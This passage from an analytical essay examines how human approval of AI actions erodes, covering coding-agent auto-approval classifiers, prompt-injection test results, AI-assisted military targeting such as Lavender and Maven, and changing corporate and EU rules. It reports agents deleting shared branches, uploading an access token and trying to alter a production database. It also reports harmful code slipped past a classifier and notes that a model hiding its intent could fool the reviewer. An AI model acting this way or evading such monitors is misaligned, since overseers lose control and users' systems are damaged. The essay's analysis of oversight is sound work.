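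In August, Willison asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. Later that month, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had got harmful code past auto mode. Willison's objection is sound, but it applies at least as strongly to a tired human reviewer. It supports using a sandbox with either kind of reviewer, and according to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode can run together with the company's own sandbox.

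### Codex and other agents

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex runs by default in a sandbox, where it can write only inside the project folder and has no network access. The agent needs approval only to go beyond these limits. In June 2026, approval requests still went to the user by default, but users could choose Auto-review, a setting that sends the requests to a second agent.

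*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused 7. After the refusals, Codex found a safer way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

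Codex users had loosened their settings just as Claude Code users had. A "sizable minority" within OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file permanently allowed a command that starts another Codex session with all checks off. This suggests that the cause was the burden of prompts in general, not a flaw in one company's design.

In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review stopped 90.3 percent of artificial cases of overreach. It stopped 99.3 percent of prompt injections that involved running remote code, stealing secrets or uploading data, but only 90.2 percent once destructive deletions and data tampering were included. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses were not serious. They also warn that Auto-review does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, which could make a harmful request look innocent or do its damage inside the sandbox.

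Anthropic paid an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to compare the two products in 72 prompt injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against an OpenAI model with Auto-review. However, only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's models with auto mode off, so the trial shows much more about the models than about the classifier. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Still, the two companies were competing on safety as well as speed, which the race model barely accounts for.

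Other agents give users similar choices. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes GitHub's Copilot CLI, where a user can grant a permission for a whole session, and Cursor, whose Auto-Run mode can skip approvals altogether. The paper also cites Anthropic's finding that sandboxing cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84 percent. A correctly configured sandbox is the least risky of these ways to reduce interruptions.

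### What fewer interruptions are worth

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic's website, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did under the old default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started an agent at 10 p.m. and by morning had three pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the product. He had previously built a system that approved routine actions automatically and sent sensitive ones to a person. When auto mode came out, he dropped that system for auto mode, which seldom asks for approval.

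Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on its business plans produce about 25 percent more pull requests. Some of that difference may exist because those users chose auto mode, and early adopters may already be unusually productive. Still, most users would notice the time saved on the first day, but few would notice a slightly higher chance of losing a database. Anthropic also benefits, because longer runs make its most capable models more useful. It stopped charging Pro, Max, Ultra and Team users for the classifier's computing costs, which removed one of the remaining reasons to keep approving actions manually.

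At Adobe and Nuro, both Anthropic customers, agents work alone, but engineers still review their finished pull requests. This moves the human check from each command to the final product. It protects less against damage done along the way, such as a deleted database, and it works only if someone has time to read the finished code.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company where time for review ran short. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm set a goal of doubling engineers' output with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, an active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as before the goal was set.

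The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share that got any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39 to 21 percent. Automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

Human reviewers were doing more real reviewing by the end, even though they commented on a smaller share of pull requests. For every 100 pull requests before the order, there were about 310 at the end. Reviewers commented on 39 of the original 100 and about 65 of the later 310. But the number no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Most of the later pull requests went through without a human comment, which could happen without any reviewer becoming lazier.

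Late in this period, the firm openly changed its rules and began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Part of the earlier thinning of review looks more like drift, because the median reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled while reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. The queue for proper review never returned to its old speed. Among pull requests with a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the rush and at least 73 in 2026. Average delays improved because more work bypassed that queue.

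The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which gives the substitution some support. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but counting reversals does not detect security holes or code that is hard to maintain. The firm's chosen measure tracked the gain in speed but nothing about the review. The order was also not the only cause of the strain on reviewers. Output barely changed when the officer announced the target and rose mainly as developers started using AI and then used it more, so reviewers at a firm with the same tools and no target might have been overwhelmed too.

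### Where human approval came back

Anthropic responded to its own incidents mainly by improving the classifier that checks agents' actions. Its internal log includes an agent that deleted shared branches after misreading an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's access token, and one that tried to change a production database. Engineers used cases from the log to illustrate what auto mode should block. ISAF's commanders, by contrast, had responded to disastrous air strikes by requiring more of the approving officer.

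Some customers kept manual approval for certain kinds of work. An engineer at the payroll software company Gusto switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand when his agent is working on production infrastructure. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he told Vorwerck. The Nuro engineer reviews anything the agent writes about a colleague's code before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic picked these customers for a promotional article, and none of them mentions an accident as the reason for keeping manual approval. They kept it where a mistake would harm or embarrass them personally, which fits the idea that safeguards survive where somebody has a selfish interest in them.

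Anthropic has kept or added a few approval prompts. For organisations that use its settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, agents still start in manual mode. An agent in auto mode must ask for approval the first time it uses its file tools to read a file outside the project. Unattended runs with no chosen mode now also start in manual mode, although some could previously start in auto mode. Since nobody is there to respond during these runs, any action that needs approval fails unless the developer has arranged for it in advance.

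The prompt that is hardest to disable covers commands that would erase a critical location, such as the user's home directory. If Claude Code recognises such a command, no allow-rule can approve it. In auto mode, Claude Code asks the user in the terminal and refuses the command if nobody answers within two minutes. The prompt appears even in bypass mode, but version 2.1.311 added a setting to turn it off in that mode, called CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS.

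## Human approval in AI-assisted targeting and military policy

Armed forces have mostly automated the work that comes before approval, whereas makers of coding agents have let a machine take over much of the approving. Military software finds and ranks targets, and a person still has to approve the attack. The written approval requirement can therefore stay the same while a program takes over work that analysts did. Israel's war in Gaza is the best-known case, but the Israeli army also loosened its rules there, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm came from the software.

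### The order of 7 October

At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas-led gunmen attacked Israel and killed about 1,200 people, Israel's military leadership gave mid-ranking officers the authority to attack a wide range of military targets even if a strike put up to 20 civilians at risk (Reuters, *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*). A New York Times investigation revealed the order (Kingsley, 2024, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*). In earlier wars with Hamas, officers could approve many strikes only if they expected no civilian deaths. They could sometimes risk five and, rarely, ten, according to The Jerusalem Post.

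The American cut-off value in Iraq had reportedly once been higher, at 30, but the Israeli order gave mid-ranking officers the authority to apply the limit of 20. Israel delegated authority and tolerated more civilian deaths at the same time, as the United States had in its war against Islamic State in 2015.

The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed after 7 October but said its methods had consistently followed the law, according to Country News. A senior officer told the Times that the leadership had believed Israel's existence was at stake. This fits Crawford's argument, made about the United States, that armies loosen their rules when they fear losing.

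A limit on expected deaths reliably limits actual deaths only if the estimates are accurate. If planners undercount the people in a building by half, a limit of 20 permits a strike that kills 40. The Times found that officers relied on disputed methods of estimating the risk and attacked with less intelligence than in earlier wars, according to JTA's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7*. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* notes that the Times also used data from Airwars, a monitoring group that had documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. Officers may have expected that many deaths and approved the strikes under the new limit, or they may have expected far fewer and been wrong.

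### Twenty seconds

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), published in +972 Magazine in April 2024, reported that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that there was little human oversight of the system. Six Israeli intelligence officers described how it worked. A second program, Where's Daddy?, tracked the marked men so that the army could bomb them at home, and a third, Habsora ("the Gospel"), picked out buildings as targets.

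Early in the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without thoroughly checking why the program had chosen a name or looking at the raw intelligence. In an excerpt published by Longreads (2024), one officer said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp". That officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to confirm that the target was male.

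The officers knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases, according to +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*. At that rate, a list of 10,000 names would include about 1,000 people who did not meet even the army's own loose criteria. Checking the target's sex would catch an error only if Lavender had marked a woman. More time would not have helped unless the officer had used it to examine the underlying intelligence.

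If the army had dropped the requirement to look at the evidence, the officer who spent 20 seconds was obeying the rules. Officers may also have checked less as they used the system more. In testimony quoted by Common Dreams, another officer, identified as B., recalled that "at first, we did checks", which suggests practical drift in addition to a rule change.

Fortune (2024) reported that the army described Lavender as a "database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and said the army did not carry out strikes when the expected civilian harm was excessive. Calling Lavender a database does not contradict the officers, because a database that scores people becomes a target list once officers treat it as one. The claim about civilian harm depends on what the army considered excessive, and the officers said it accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas member.

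Six anonymous witnesses cannot establish how a whole army behaved. They may have wanted to shift blame onto the program or their commanders, and they may not have seen what colleagues checked before or after them. No outsider has audited the 10 percent error rate. The 20-second figure was originally one officer's account of a personal habit, although the magazine's later article attributes it to "intelligence officers" in general. It is weak evidence of how long approvals typically took, but better evidence that an officer could approve strikes that quickly without anyone stepping in. The loosening of the casualty limit is much better established. The Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped select or vet targets, and the army concedes that the rules changed.

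### What the rule did and what the software did

Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, told +972 that how the army used these systems came down to "human decisions". That is true of the casualty limit, which generals set. But the magazine also reports that the software generated more targets in a day than staff could produce in a year. Without the software, officers would have had far fewer targets to apply the new limit to.

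The two changes multiply each other. Suppose analysts working by hand can find 10 targets a week, and software can find 100. Suppose also that the average strike kills 2 civilians under the old limit and 6 under the new one. The weekly deaths are then:

| | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| Targets found by hand | 20 | 60 |
| Targets found by software | 200 | 600 |

Deaths rise by 580 a week when the army both loosens the limit and uses the software. The looser limit alone would have added 40, and the software alone 180. The other 360 occur only when the army has both, so the share of deaths caused by the AI can't be given as a single percentage.

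These numbers are invented, and the real ones would be hard to find because the army adopted the new limit and Lavender's lists in the same early phase of the war. Other choices added to the toll. The army often used unguided bombs on low-ranking men because it did not want to spend expensive ones on what an officer called "garbage targets". It also chose to attack people at home, where their families were. A careful approver would have had reason to object to both choices, whether a person or a program had supplied the name.

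### American targeting in 2026

US Central Command confirmed in March 2026 that it was using AI tools to manage data for its operations against Iran. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They reportedly used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence on a digital map, with Anthropic's language model Claude. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the combination helped identify priority targets and select munitions. Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that the Pentagon then moved to give Maven stable long-term funding.

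Bombing a thousand targets in a day means hitting one every 86 seconds on average, but planners may have had months to check the list beforehand. The strike on the school in Minab seems to have resulted from an outdated entry that nobody rechecked. Some critics blame AI for errors in the campaign, but its role in the Minab strike is unclear.

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that in 2022 an Army corps using Maven used 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many of the 2,000 were presumably moving information around rather than checking it, but each had some chance of noticing that a building on the list had become a school. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, made a similar point in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. He said conventional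 planning builds in checks by bringing together people with different expertise, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI reached its answer.

Large staffs make terrible mistakes too. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite the bombings of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the Kunduz hospital in 2015. A system that compares every target with current maps might have prevented either one. Whether Maven reduces such errors has to be tested separately from how many staff it saves.

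American officials insist that people remain in charge. Admiral Cooper of Central Command wrote that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", according to CNN. Neither statement covers how long approvers look at a proposed target, what they see, or how many they refuse. Officers using Lavender also made the final decision. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval might not be enough to ensure control.

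The Pentagon is also changing its written procedure. In April 2026 it approved a new targeting doctrine without publishing it. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays the main change, drawn from internal documents that Bloomberg obtained. The existing rules assume that a human operator starts each action, while the new doctrine envisions AI starting some steps under human supervision. For those steps, a person would move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". A defence official responded that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets on their own.

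### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 (*DoDD 3000.09*) and revised in 2023 (*Autonomy in Weapon Systems*). Its central sentence, almost unchanged in the revision, requires engineers to design weapons so that the people who use them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force.

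The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets on its own once switched on, and sets out how such a weapon can be approved. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, stresses that the directive bans no type of weapon and only adds a review. Yet *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published by NOTUS, quotes a defence official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". If American forces do always keep a human in the loop, their practice is stricter than the directive requires, and they could relax it considerably without amending the directive.

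The review has two stages:

1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment and takes account of the risk to people who are not targets. The weapon must also keep to the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions.
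2. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The three officials now look for evidence from realistic tests, trained operators, clear ways to switch functions off, and a completed legal review.

A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, missions or targets sends it back through both stages.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review. The largest exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only the targets an operator has selected. Others cover supervised systems that shoot down incoming attacks on a base or ship, and weapons that use only non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. Any of the reviewing officials can also ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver clause sets no time limit, but the general requirement to design for human judgment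 still applies.

It is unclear how much effect the review has ever had. A spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or the Pentagon had waived the review for any that did. As of March 2023, Kahn had found no evidence that this had changed. Some officials saw the review as a barrier to autonomous weapons, so developers may also have had a reason to keep their designs in the semi-autonomous category, much as the strike cell in Syria had a reason to call its strikes self-defence.

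The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, which seems to leave out programs like Lavender or Maven that supply targets to a human approver. Even software inside a weapon may find, identify and prioritise targets without triggering the review, as long as the operator controls the decision to select them. The definition does not specify how long the operator must look or what evidence he must see, so a twenty-second approval would seem to satisfy it.

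### Vague wording

Critics have complained about the word "appropriate" since the beginning. Human Rights Watch (2023) and Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic noted that the revision still did not explain it. The vagueness is deliberate. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the US mission to the UN explained in 2016 that the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. This is reasonable up to a point, since a ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile, while officers planning to bomb a house can usually wait.

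A vague requirement makes practical drift very hard to prove. If an order requires ten minutes of live video, anyone with the log can see when officers start watching for only three. If it requires appropriate judgment, watching for any of ten minutes, three minutes or twenty seconds could comply, and each commander can regard the latest habit as appropriate. Human Rights Watch warned in a 2026 briefing that the standard of civilian protection could drift downward in this way as states get used to less human judgment.

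Just Security gives two examples of how practice might shift. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but as of 2023 an operator still had to make the final decision to attack. Only policy and the company's configuration of the system kept a human in the loop. The directive gives some protection, because it requires senior approval before commanders use a weapon outside its exemption. In the second example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, which counts as an operator-selected target, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may then search the area for them one by one. If commanders routinely allow this, machines will choose more of the targets without any change to the directive.

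### Speed, jamming and adversaries

Jamming gives supporters of autonomy a strong argument, because a drone that needs last-minute human approval becomes useless when an enemy blocks its radio link. In June 2025 Ukrainian operators chose aircraft on Russian airfields as targets, and their drones could finish the attack on their own after losing the signal. Russia had already fielded the V2U drone, which Ukrainian intelligence says can select and attack targets without an operator. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that American policy must account for what adversaries are introducing.

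The British army's prototype Asgard system is meant to cut the time between finding a target and attacking it from hours or days to minutes. If only one side can do this, the other side's artillery may be destroyed before it can fire.

Human Rights Watch replies that an army that chooses a faster method cannot then use lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that supervision turns into rubber-stamping under short deadlines, and that an enemy can exploit automation by feeding it false data. The army may have created the time pressure itself, but the officer who has to decide still faces it. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, describes a commander answering for a machine's recommendation "on a clock that closes in ninety seconds".

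These arguments justify less autonomy than their supporters sometimes suggest. Jamming is a good reason to let a weapon finish an attack on a target that a person has already examined, but not to let it choose whom to attack. Speed is decisive against incoming missiles, and the directive already exempts most such defences. Speed matters much less when the target is a man asleep at home, because the army could attack him the next day, after somebody has read the file.

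### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon made agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to develop military uses of their models, according to the Brennan Center. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI. Anthropic refused to remove contract terms that barred its models from use in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

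Anthropic's terms on autonomous weapons were stricter than the Pentagon's own directive, which allows such weapons after a review. The contract did not allow Claude in them at all. The deputy secretary could waive the review but not a supplier's contract, so the contract was a useful outside limit. It was a narrow limit, however, because a system that proposes targets for a person to approve is not a fully autonomous weapon. The military was reportedly using Claude for this kind of work in Iran during the dispute.

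The Pentagon has a serious argument for its position. A defence official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command. Congress can question a defence secretary, but voters have no say in a company's terms of service, and the company could loosen them as easily as it wrote them. The argument would be stronger if the law set limits of its own, but "any lawful use" permits a great deal. According to CNN, the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the targeting process they may use AI.

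Anthropic's refusal also had less effect once the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. In April, Google reportedly agreed to allow use for "any lawful government purpose". Its contract includes wording against autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human supervision and control, according to an analysis from Fudan University. That wording relies on the word "appropriate", which is also used in the directive and is undefined.

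### The pending rules and the new command

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum telling the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, or by early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the previous revision and co-wrote the nine-country study of automation bias, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the update because the military wants reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to put human decision-making into law.

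The draft 2027 defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved on 10 June would write the directive's review into law and require that commanders can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. According to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, Senator Mark Kelly had promoted that phrase. The draft would also forbid using AI to decide on launching a nuclear weapon. Liang notes that the committee otherwise largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

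The draft repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but NOTUS found that it still does not say what that judgment would look like. Its record-keeping and reporting provisions could achieve more. Systems would have to record the data and logic behind each target selection, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. An inspector could then compare the machine's proposals with the approver's actions and see whether checks were becoming less thorough. But the testing office that would have to certify these weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, and the civilian harm programme has already shown that a legal duty achieves little without staff.

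The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon, but it would close the gap that Lavender and Maven expose by telling the Pentagon to revise its guidelines to cover AI that supports or recommends decisions about force, including systems that develop targets. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that such systems need oversight "at a minimum", but he also worried whether the restrictions would loosen fast enough as the AI improved. Congress had still not settled the bill by 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include strong limits.

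Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building an organisation to use more of these weapons. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that, under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon aims to choose the commander by 7 January and have the command operating by 1 October 2027. Such a command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" without it.

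A single commander might find it easier to tighten an approval requirement for every drone unit, as ISAF's generals did for air strikes in Afghanistan, but he would have less reason to. The generals thought that careless strikes were losing them the war, whereas the new command's task under the memo is to build unmanned forces quickly and make them cheaper than the enemy's.

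## Competition and the written rules of AI companies and regulators

In early 2026, while Anthropic was refusing the Pentagon's contract terms, it was also rewriting its own safety framework. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish such a framework, which sets out the safeguards the company must have before it trains or releases a dangerous model. These commitments apply to a model as a whole and do not require a person to approve its later actions. But the companies date each version and usually explain the changes, so the frameworks are useful for testing whether competition changes written safeguards.

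### The competitor clauses

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models became too capable for the safeguards it had ready. It rejected the excuse that rivals were taking the same risks. If other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote in a footnote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Anthropic could imagine loosening the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments.

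The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective 15 October 2024, came close to accepting competitors' weaker safeguards as an excuse for lowering the company's own. A new footnote covered the case where another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in that case, because its own models would add only a little risk. It would then acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic kept the clause in its May 2025 revision.

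OpenAI (2023) published its first Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) announced the second version on 15 April 2025. Among the changes it listed was a clause saying that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

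Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks. The clause could let the least careful company set the standard for everyone. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 percent of attempts to misuse a model, and a newcomer releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 40 percent. OpenAI could drop to 41 percent and still be more protective than the newcomer. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, unless OpenAI concluded that misusers would go to the newcomer anyway. A company under competitive pressure would have an incentive to reach that conclusion.

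### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective 24 February 2026, removed the general promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet.

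In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. Such a model is roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to hold its own back until it can make a strong case for safety. It also promises to delay if all the competitors that have one, or soon will, can show strong safety measures that Anthropic can't yet match.

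Suppose instead that Anthropic has three close rivals, and only two of them can show that their models are safe. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all of its rivals are careful. The race model predicts that a leader in this situation will skimp on safety. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing even then, but the decision would be up to the company.

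Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite in an accompanying post. It said that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking other companies and governments to act. It also said that governments had moved slowly and were putting competitiveness first, and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, since a RAND study described the highest level of security for a model as "currently not possible". Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

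The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and asked why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep. The critics are right about the 2023 policy, which explicitly ruled out competition as an excuse. Their case against the 2024 version is weaker, because its footnotes already allowed an exception. But Anthropic did not use that exception. It wrote in February that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen". It rewrote the rule because it expected competition to make the rule too burdensome, without waiting for a rival to release anything dangerous.

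The other two reasons do not make competition less important. A company without rivals could wait until it could secure a model and tell how dangerous it was. Waiting puts a company at a disadvantage when its rivals do not wait. Still, a company would also lose money by pausing, and blaming rivals is a more flattering explanation. The published versions do not show how much the money mattered.

Competition has also pushed the other way. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, as Anthropic had hoped. OpenAI also added its competitor clause six months after Anthropic added one, although the timing alone does not show that OpenAI copied it.

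### Changes that rivals do not explain

Some loosening came from operational pressure. Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) describes a review of the policy's first year. The company had finished one round of danger tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The 2024 policy extended the interval to six months, and Anthropic explained that the shorter deadline had led to rushed testing. Practical drift can evidently end in a rule change, since a team missed a written requirement and the company then relaxed it, although the delay was trivial and Anthropic's explanation is plausible.

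Anthropic also narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025, so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. It argued that the few employees able to do so hardly affected the risk. That same month, it put the standard into effect for the first time. The company may have been right about the risk, but the timing suggests that it looked more closely at how hard the requirement would be to meet once it had to meet it.

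At least one of the small revisions increased oversight instead. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body it consults on changes to the policy, the power to request an outside review of the company's risk reports.

### Approving a model and approving an action

The frameworks do require approval, but for decisions about models. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve each report on the risks of its models. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Trust must approve it as well. This resembles the casualty cut-off value in Iraq, which sent the most troubling strikes to a higher authority. The extra approval could also become a formality, and readers cannot tell from the published rule whether it has.

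A few senior people make these decisions every three to six months, with a long report and colleagues' comments to consult. A developer who answers a hundred permission prompts a day works under very different conditions, so the frameworks provide almost no evidence about approval fatigue or how carefully people read prompts.

They are better evidence of what a company does with a written safeguard when keeping it might mean falling behind rivals. The same executives, facing the same rivals, also decide when an agent must ask for permission. If competition was part of the reason they gave up a prominent promise to pause, they would probably give up a permission prompt for the same reason. However, Anthropic publicly justified auto mode mostly by citing users' inattention and the classifier's results, and has not admitted a competitive motive there as it did for the pause.

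### Article 14 and its postponement

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates human oversight of what a system does. Its Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. The maker must design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it goes wrong;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
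- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop it safely, with a button or something similar.

Another article obliges the organisation using the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities from this rule if they consider it disproportionate. For everything else, the oversight must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, a standard nearly as open to interpretation as the word "appropriate" in the Pentagon's directive. An overseer with a stop button and a warning about automation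 bias could still miss six in seven dangerous requests, as Anthropic's paid testers did. And because a coding agent is not usually a high-risk system, Article 14 would not have required Claude Code to keep its approval prompts.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, and a year later for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. On 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

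The rivals in this case were other economies. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause, arguing that it would help Europe compete. The European Commission proposed the amendment that November, as part of a programme to simplify digital rules and make European firms more competitive. Its specific reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed for compliance were not ready. That is a reasonable basis for some delay, since firms can hardly show that they meet unfinished standards, but the competitiveness argument better explains why the Commission was looking for duties to relax. Civil-society groups called the wider package a rollback of digital rights.

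The Commission's proposal left the wording of Article 14 unchanged, so formally it postponed the duty rather than weakening it. The delay nevertheless has a permanent effect on some systems. Under the Act's transitional rule, most systems already on the market when the duties begin have to comply only if their makers later change the design significantly, and the proposal moved that cut-off together with the deadline. If a company starts selling a recruitment tool to private employers in early 2027 and never redesigns it, the tool may never have to meet Article 14, although it would have had to under the original date.

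Delay could also discourage firms from preparing. Pentagon staff stopped working on civilian harm when they expected their superiors to abolish the programme, and a firm that expects a second postponement has a similar reason to spend its money elsewhere.

### Who tightened the rules in 2026

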